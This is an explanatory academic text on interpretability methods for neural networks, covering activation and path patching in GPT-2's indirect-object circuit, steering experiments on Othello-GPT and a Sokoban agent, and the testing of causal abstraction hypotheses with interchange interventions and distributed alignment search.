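When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its original logit difference. That is good evidence that the circuit can do most of the task, but it doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. To test that, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, expecting similar losses if the circuit was complete. Removing random sets of heads gave small gaps between the two, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as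 large as the original logit difference.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a general way to state and test claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

### How interactions change the ranking of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences, in which the altered sentence had three unrelated names. The table shows some of the circuit's heads and their effects on the logit difference. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

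| Head | Role | Restoring | Corrupting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

The name movers resemble the OR case. Restoring head 9.9 has the largest effect of any head, but corrupting it does little damage when the rest of the network processes the intact sentence. Head 9.6 ranks second by restoring but 142nd by corrupting, and by the second measure it appears to hurt performance, so a researcher using only the standard estimate would have dismissed it.

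The heads that detect the repeated name resemble the AND case. Ranking heads by the effect of corrupting them puts all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but ranking them by the effect of restoring them puts only head 5.5 there. A likely reason is that the altered sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so restoring the signal to avoid the repeated name doesn't help because the name movers have no "John" to copy.

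How closely the rankings from restoring and corrupting agree depends on the inputs. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two inputs differ by one word, their correlation was 0.996. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the altered sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

Choosing very similar inputs avoids most of the disagreement, but it can also hide parts of the mechanism. With swapped names, the corrupting estimate ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26, not even head 5.5, which ranked second with unrelated names. Artificial test networks can also be falsely reassuring. Researchers often check their methods on transformers that a program called Tracr builds from known algorithms, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in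 99 of 129 such networks.

Because heads interact, it is also hard to predict a group's effect from the heads' separate scores. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

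Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it, because it carries information about a head's role. This seems right, since neither estimate is the head's true importance. One estimate measures the head's effect when the rest of the run is altered, and the other measures it when the rest is intact. Both are also averages over sentences that behave very differently. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the restoring effect varied across sentence pairs by more than its average size.

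### How the metric and the alteration change the result

Early studies often altered a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. Using factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16, suggesting that the model retrieves facts there, but the peak was far less pronounced with swapped words. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

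They suspect that noise disrupts the network instead of just removing information. On intact indirect-object sentences, the name movers give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping a name keeps this pattern but switches the names' roles. With noise, the name movers split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovers only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap.

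Patching several layers together also inflates the peak effect, which was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. The joint result therefore measures the effect of the group and is weak evidence about any single layer in it.

Which word researchers alter matters as much as how they alter it. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of the repeated name, patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they altered the first mention and the other name, nearly every version of the method detected all three.

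Measuring probability instead of the logit difference can hide components that work against the right answer. After a name swap, the model gave the originally correct name a probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower that by more than 0.03, so the negative name mover head 11.10, with an effect of −0.022, didn't stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no such floor, and measuring it revealed the head.

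Probability also exaggerates changes near a tipping point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. They trust the logit difference most, but it can also mislead. On an altered input, the model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one. A patch that merely damages the model lowers its confidence in the wrong answer, which raises the logit difference and looks like recovery. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this.

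### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, so testing GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 144 patched runs per pair of inputs. Testing every connection between components takes far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by assuming that the output changes in a straight line:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) · ∇ₐm.

The gradient ∇ₐm gives the rate at which the metric m changes with each entry of the activation a in the base run. Computing the activations takes two ordinary runs, and computing the gradients for every component takes one backward pass, the same kind of calculation used in training.

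The estimate fails when the response isn't linear. Suppose a later layer computes y = min(1, a), and a is 3 on the intact input and 0 on the altered one. At a = 3, y has levelled off and the gradient is 0, so the method predicts that corrupting a will have no effect, but the real patch lowers y from 1 to 0.

Gradients also miss some components that a step-by-step search would find. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search that works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. If y = a OR b and both are active, corrupting a changes nothing, so the search discards a. Corrupting b then changes y, so the search keeps b. Gradients score each component while the other is still active, so both score near zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods miss every OR connection when corrupting and every AND connection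 when restoring. The search finds part of each, but which part depends on the order of testing.

Their remedy is to run the chosen method in both directions, corrupting and restoring, and compare the results. They label connections that appear only when corrupting as AND, those that appear only when restoring as OR, and those that appear both times as additive. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically joined heads with different functions. The labels are reliable only if both directions select about the same number of connections. If corrupting selects many more, some additive connections are mislabelled as AND.

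### When several causes are each sufficient

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods systematically miss such causes because they test whether changing one component alone would change the output.

Even a partial overlap between components leads to underestimates when each is tested alone. In a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date with a later year, replacing the second MLP's output with an average lowered the score by 0.374, and replacing the third's lowered it by 0.517. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum.

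Mueller also points out that one component in a network can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. Suppose the input sets two components, A = s and B = s, and the output is y = A − B. Changing s changes A, and changing A alone changes y, but changing s leaves y at 0. A path of influential connections from a component to the output therefore doesn't prove that the component affects the output.

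Patching in both directions finds the components of a pure OR or a pure AND, but it can still miss every component when the two are combined. An example is y = (a AND b) OR (c AND d), with all four components at 1 on the intact input and 0 on the altered one. Restoring a alone does nothing, because b is still 0. Corrupting a alone does nothing either, because c and d still produce the output. The same is true of b, c and d. Restoring a and b together reveals the first pair, but, as with ablation, there are too many combinations to test them all. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers without testing every combination. They had noticed that heads of each type came in several copies, so they removed all the main name movers at once and looked for heads that had taken over.

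## Can a network be made to act on a false internal state?

Activation patching can only supply states that the network produces on some other input. Researchers can also construct a state by adding a chosen direction to an activation, so that it represents something untrue of the current input. For example, if the edited activation represents a black disc on a game board as white, the network should choose moves that would be right if the disc were white.

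### Writing a state in

The experimenter first needs a direction d for the false content. One option is the set of weights that a linear probe has learned for it. Another, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes, is a difference of means. Researchers record activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the direction to the activation h, which they call steering:

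h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. In the earlier example, h was (3, 1), d was (0.6, 0.8) and the reading along d was 2.6. Adding 2d gives (4.2, 2.6), whose reading is 4.6. The experimenter can also swap the old reading for a chosen value r, using h′ = h + (r − h · d)d. Suppose positive readings stand for a singular subject and negative ones for a plural. Setting r to −2.6 gives (−0.12, −3.16), and BERT should now prefer "wave" even though the subject is singular.

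Removing a state can't test whether a network will act on a false one, because erasing the number of a singular subject leaves no state that represents it as plural. Writing in "plural" should cause a specific mistake that the researcher can predict beforehand and that general damage is less likely to produce. Harding also uses separate tests, ablating a state to test whether the network uses it and correcting the state to test for misrepresentation. An induced error shows that the network can act on a state with false content, but not that it ever makes this error without intervention.

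### Othello-GPT

The best-known early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games, each written only as a list of the squares played. The training data included no boards or rules, yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

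A nonlinear probe could read the colour of each square from the network's activations with an error as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. A single edit didn't last, because the next layer restored the original disc using information from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in all five layers from the fourth to the last.

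They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Whole-state patching could not have tested these boards, because no legal game could serve as the source input.

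Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly because their linear probes were only about 80% accurate. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes had used the wrong categories. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6% accurate. Adding one of these directions at every layer cut errors from 2.723 to 0.10 in interventions meant to flip a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 in those meant to erase one.

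### Overwriting a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance, so it would have had to learn any planning by itself. It had three layers, each with a vector of 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updated every layer three times before each move.

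Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from each square's 32 numbers, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The labels came from what the agent went on to do. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, as we would expect if it were still working out a plan.

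To overwrite a plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They made two changes:

- At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to each square on the short route.
- They added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent had stepped there.

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In a second set of levels, they did the same for the route the agent pushes a box along. Each set had 200 levels, made by flipping and rotating 25 designs. As a control, they used vectors from untrained, randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes.

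| Edited plan | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | Trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own path | Random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path | Trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path | Random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's own path at layer 3, the standard deviation was 37.9 points, larger than the average, so some random vectors must have steered the agent well. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The margin over random vectors is therefore more informative than the raw success rate. For box paths, that margin is only 25 points at layer 1, which is fairly weak evidence, but 76 points at layer 3, the widest in the table.

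When an edit to the Othello network's internal state marks a black disc as white, that state is false because the disc on the board is still black. The Sokoban agent, however, may follow a route that an edit adds to its plan, which makes the plan true even if the agent wasn't going to take that route before. Othello is therefore the clearer case of misrepresentation, but the Sokoban experiment shows that an inserted state can guide a long series of actions.

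Bush and colleagues also wrote better plans into the agent's internal state. They used another 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent needs later. The agent solved none of these without extra computing time. Marking a step into the corridor, or a push that moved the box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This is closer to the correcting intervention Harding describes. At layer 2, marking the agent's step worked very well, but marking the box's push did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, marking the box's push worked much better than marking the agent's step.

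*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on a separately trained network of the same design, reports a different ranking. It found that single channels (each being one of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares) stand for movement in a given direction, and it measured how often editing them made the agent's next move a different, chosen action. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, but editing those for the agent's movement worked only 53.2% of the time. Edits using directions from probes worked 82.5% of the time for box movement and 20.7% for the agent's movement. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included moves when it was. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built for the agent's own path, the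 agent chooses its route while walking to the boxes, which probably explains why their edits to that path worked so well.

### Whether the effect takes the normal route

A state written into a network might produce the expected behaviour by a route the network doesn't normally use. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under practical assumptions that almost surely no prompt could produce the internal state that steering does. They warn against treating successful steering as evidence of what prompts can make a model do. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such unusual states are sometimes harmless and sometimes activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs.

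One check is to examine what happens between the edit and the output. Four moves after editing a plan, Bush and colleagues decoded it again from the final layer. In their examples, the plan now followed the long route, even though they had written a direction into only the first square of that route. The agent seems to have planned the rest itself, but they don't report how often this happened.

A more general check is to restrict later neurons to their normal range. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this on four language models in which they had planted hidden pathways, so they knew which edits succeeded by the wrong route. The distance between an edited state and natural ones did little to identify these cases. They then reran each edit while keeping every later neuron within its range on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer, and measured how much of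 the effect disappeared. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, this loss was larger for a wrong-route success than for a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successful difference-of-means edits depended on out-of-range activity. This is evidence against only one kind of bypass, in which individual neurons leave their normal range. When Liu and Chen planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the successes that took the wrong route.

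The Othello results are harder to explain by a stray pathway. Such a pathway only has to push towards one word to change a choice between "he" and "she", but here it would have to produce nearly the whole set of legal moves for each of 1,000 different impossible boards.

### How strong the edit should be

In the Sokoban experiments, edits failed when the strength α was too low, presumably because they barely changed the plan. They also failed when α was too high, which Bush and colleagues attribute to pushing the activations outside their normal range. Marking more squares of the long route helped weak edits but made strong ones worse. A high success rate at one strength can therefore depend on choosing that strength well, and a failed edit doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant. Researchers can guard against misreading either result by testing a range of strengths and comparing each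 edit with random vectors of the same length, as Bush and colleagues did.

Even at a moderate strength, moving an activation in a straight line may take it away from the values the model normally produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop. When they moved an activation in a straight line from one day to another, it cut across the middle of the loop, and the model's answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. When they moved it around the loop, the answer passed through the days in between. Across this task and similar ones with months, letters and ages, outputs along the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural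 outputs than those along the straight path. Checking that intermediate edits give intermediate answers is therefore a stricter test than checking the end point alone.

### Control and ordinary use

Even when an edit works through the network's normal mechanisms and at a reasonable strength, it shows only that the state can control the behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the Othello edits, that the board state "causally determines the model's outputs". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) similarly describes the network as first updating its model of the board and then using that model to predict legal moves.

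Nanda and colleagues found that this order doesn't always hold. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Editing the board in the second half of the game still worked, cutting errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms, or that it makes an early guess and later refines it using the board. Under either explanation, the successful edit doesn't show how much the board contributes when nobody intervenes.

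Taufeeque and colleagues reset the stored values of the 59 channels that hold the Sokoban agent's plan, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they reset the 37 other channels. Resetting a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the agent ordinarily relies on its stored plan, and the edits to the same channels show that their contents affect which way it moves.

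## How can we test what a representation stands for?

Activation patching can show that copying a state changes a network's answer, but the change may fit several descriptions of what the state stands for. A state that switches the answer from "different" to "same" might represent that two objects match, or just which object came first. To decide between these descriptions, researchers write each one as a causal model, a small set of variables with a rule for calculating each from the others. They then check whether patching the network gives the results each model predicts.

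### Matching a network to a causal model

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One causal model of this task first calculates S = x + y and then adds z. If the network works the same way, some location inside it should stand for S. On the input (1, 2, 3), the causal model outputs 6. If we keep that input but set S to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), the model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The matching experiment patches the location's activation from the source input (4, 5, 6) into the network's run on the base input (1, 2, 3). The network should then output 12 if the location stands for x + y, but 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if it stands for x alone.

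Causal abstraction is the general form of this requirement. It needs a map τ that translates states of the network N into values of the variables in the causal model M, and a map ω that translates interventions on N into interventions on M. M is an abstraction of N if

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(M_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here Nᵢ is the network with the intervention in place, and Run gives the values of all its variables once the calculation is complete. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the causal model. In the simplest kind, constructive abstraction, each variable of M corresponds to its own group of neurons, and some neurons may belong to no group.

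Networks can fail this test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to two networks trained to classify the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The rules that generated the correct labels compare matching phrases and combine the results step by step. A BERT model classified 88% of the test examples correctly, and patching showed that it partly followed the same steps. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, classified 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

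### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that matches its causal model exactly. The network's input is two pairs of 0s and 1s, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). The correct output is 1 if the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither, and 0 otherwise. The causal model is a circuit of three XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate B₁ compares x₁ with x₂, gate B₂ compares x₃ with x₄, and the last gate compares the outputs of B₁ and B₂.

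The network's first layer has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum p = h₁ + h₂ equals |x₁ − x₂|, and q = h₃ + h₄ equals |x₃ − x₄|. The remaining layers compute

y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q).

We read the answer as 1 if y is at most 0, and as 0 if y is positive. (The network finally replaces any negative y with 0, which doesn't change the reading.)

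| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 1 |

The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, with equal values meaning that the first pair matches. In the base input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so y is −1.98, which is read as 1. In the source input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches, so h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Copying these values into the base run makes p = 0 and leaves q = 1, so y becomes 0.01, which is read as 0. The circuit gives the same answer when B₁ is set to 1 and B₂ stays at 0.

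The source (0, 0, 1, 1) provides a harder test. Both of its pairs match, so it gives 1 on its own, as the base does. With B₁ taken from the source and B₂ from the base, the circuit predicts 0, and the patched network gives 0.01, which is read as 0. If the patch simply carried over the source's answer, the output would be 1.

An alternative hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ stand for x₁. With the source (1, 1, 1, 0), x₁ is 1 in both the base and the source, so this hypothesis predicts that the patch will leave the answer at 1. But the patch changes the answer to 0, because the first pair matches in the source. Across all 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source, the hypothesis that the units represent whether the pair matches predicts every result correctly, while the x₁ hypothesis predicts 128, which is no better than guessing.

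### Interchange intervention accuracy

The share of patches whose results the causal model predicts correctly is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(b; h ← h(s)) = M(b; V ← V(s)) ],

where h is the patched part of the network, V is the matching variable, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat IIA as a measure of approximate abstraction, since trained networks rarely match a causal model exactly. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA just measures how often the network and the model agree without any patching.

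A high IIA is incomplete evidence for a hypothesis. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA compares only final outputs and ignores the causal model's other variables and the rules that connect them. IIA is also an average, so it hides where the failures occur. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore separates the inputs on which patches behave as predicted from the rest, and looks for a distinction that the hypothesis left out. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out rival models, because several algorithms can fit the same network, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows.

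Imperfect matches raise a further problem, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a trained network follows the XNOR circuit except on one input, where two different objects put it into the state that normally goes with matching ones. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those objects as the same. But a second causal model that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, and under that model the state is never wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we have some reason to prefer the less accurate model. That model may be simpler and so predict new cases better, or the larger system may tend to correct the odd answer as an error. IIA can't provide such a reason, because the model with the exception always scores higher on it.

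### Searching for the right subspace

In a trained network, a variable rarely has its own dedicated neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes x₁ AND x₂. Its two hidden units hold the vector (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20°, and its answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0. On the base input (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.20, or false. On the source input (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. If h₁ stood for x₁, copying its source value into the base run should make the answer true, but the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false.

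Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20° recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. If we swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the base run's units become 0.60 and 1.28. The output becomes 0.08, which counts as true, as the causal model predicts. The network represents x₁ along a direction that involves both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically:

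1. Choose a causal model, a variable V in it, a location in the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation matrix R.
3. Run the base and source inputs, and rotate their activations at that location: z_b = Rh_b and z_s = Rh_s.
4. Replace the first k entries of z_b with those of z_s, rotate the result back with R⁻¹, and let the later layers continue from there.
5. Work out the causal model's answer y* for the base input when V has its value from the source.
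6. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, −log p(y*), summed over many pairs, where p(y*) is the probability that the patched network gives to that answer. Keep the network's own weights fixed.
7. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

When k = 1, steps 3 and 4 amount to

h′ = h_b + (h_s · d − h_b · d)d,

where d is the first row of R. This is the earlier formula for setting the reading along a direction, except that the new reading comes from a source input and training chooses the direction. All other dimensions keep their base values. They may encode the causal model's other variables or, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes, activity with no role in the behaviour.

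Researchers have adapted the search in several ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, learns only the k directions it needs instead of a full rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions to use. It gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, the task that the XNOR circuit solves. DAS found subspaces for the two comparisons with an IIA of 100%. They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. The proposed variable recorded whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and IIA was again 100%.

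But the two perfect scores meant different things. The subspace for entailment could be split into two smaller ones, each representing the identity of one word. Swapping both words' identities also swaps the relation between them, so the test could not distinguish a representation of entailment from a pair of word representations. In the network that compared objects, the subspaces could not be split into representations of the individual objects. A claim about what a subspace represents is therefore stronger if researchers have also looked for more detailed variables in it and failed to find them.

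### Testing for what should not matter

DAS tests whether a predicted change occurs, while causal scrubbing tests whether the behaviour survives changes that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes causal scrubbing as testing a hypothesis through resampling that should preserve behaviour. The experimenter replaces an activation with the one produced by another input, chosen at random from those that have the same value for whatever the activation supposedly represents.

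In the XNOR network, h₁ and h₂ are (1, 0) when the first pair of inputs is 1 and 0, and (0, 1) when it is 0 and 1. If the network uses only whether the two inputs differ, swapping one state for the other should leave y unchanged, and it does. If the units stood for x₁, the swap could have changed y. However, replacing an activation that the network never uses also leaves y unchanged, so passing this test doesn't by itself show that the network uses the proposed content.

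### The triviality objection

DAS considers only rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated maps, which leaves the definition open to an old objection from philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation requires only some mapping between physical and computational states, then almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the object must also divide into parts that affect one another as the parts of the computation do. Causal abstraction makes that reply precise, but a version of the objection still applies.

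Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a second circuit for the task with two pairs. In this circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Patching D₁ never changes the answer, because nothing else in the circuit depends on D₁. If we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise, then for every input B₂ correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. The circuit therefore seems to contain the variables of the original one. It even passes the test for interventions if "setting B₁" may also include replacing the rule that computes D₂. A map this permissive counts D₁ as part of the mechanism even though D₁ plays no role in computing the answer.

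Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the map may be any reversible function within each layer, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
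- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that take their values from runs on other inputs, which is the kind that researchers normally use.

The conditions on activations suggest why the theorem holds. If every input leaves a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can work out the input and assign the value the algorithm's variable should have. And if each output has an activation that produces it, the map can send each patched combination to one that gives the required answer. The map can thus act as a huge lookup table that contains the algorithm itself. The conditions are fairly weak. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different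 inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the condition on outputs can fail in theory, but it seems to hold in practice.

The theorem doesn't show whether anyone could find such a map from limited data, so they also trained three kinds: maps that only pick out groups of neurons, rotations like those in DAS, and reversible neural networks, which can be highly nonlinear. On the task with two pairs, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers. An experimenter would normally conclude that the comparisons are no longer represented there in a usable form. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared, and IIA exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

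They then used the indirect-object task to test Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed variable was whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task by the end of training. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights at every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. The map must therefore have supplied the solution, much as a very flexible probe can learn a property that the network doesn't encode.

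Nonlinear maps didn't always succeed, though. When the proposed variable was a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the activations do seem to encode the object. The practical danger is that powerful maps make many false hypotheses look true, even if they can't make every hypothesis look true.

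### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, rotations were more informative than powerful nonlinear maps. The model began to learn the indirect-object task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, even before training began, whereas IIA with a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Running the same search on an untrained copy is therefore a useful control, because a high score there must come mostly from the map.

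Restricting the map to rotations assumes that networks represent variables linearly, which may be what the researcher wants to find out. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position. When Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote, they knew of no nonlinear representation of this kind in a pretrained large language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because linear maps may miss real variables, nonlinear maps may produce false ones, and no established principle determines how complex a map should be.

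Linear maps can also seem to reveal variables that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the absurd hypothesis that the gender of a singular subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, yet they found a subspace in which patching from a sentence about a woman pushed the model strongly towards plural verbs, even on unseen sentences. They used a rotation followed by an adjustable linear map on only two dimensions, which is barely more flexible than ordinary DAS.

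Their explanation is that the map joins two unrelated directions. Activations for men and women differ along one direction, and moving an activation along the other changes the verb. Patching the joined direction uses the difference in gender to push the activation towards a plural verb, although the model doesn't normally connect gender with the verb's number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions and the groups are far enough apart. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

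A more plausible hypothesis can go wrong in the same way. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent that the last digits sum to more than 9, so it has to carry a one. If so, patching that variable from "18 and 11", where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues could not locate the variable with rotations alone, but with the slightly more flexible map they found a subspace where patching gave the predicted answers. When they ablated this subspace, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. Other components may have made up for some of the loss, but this is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the subspace to carry a one.

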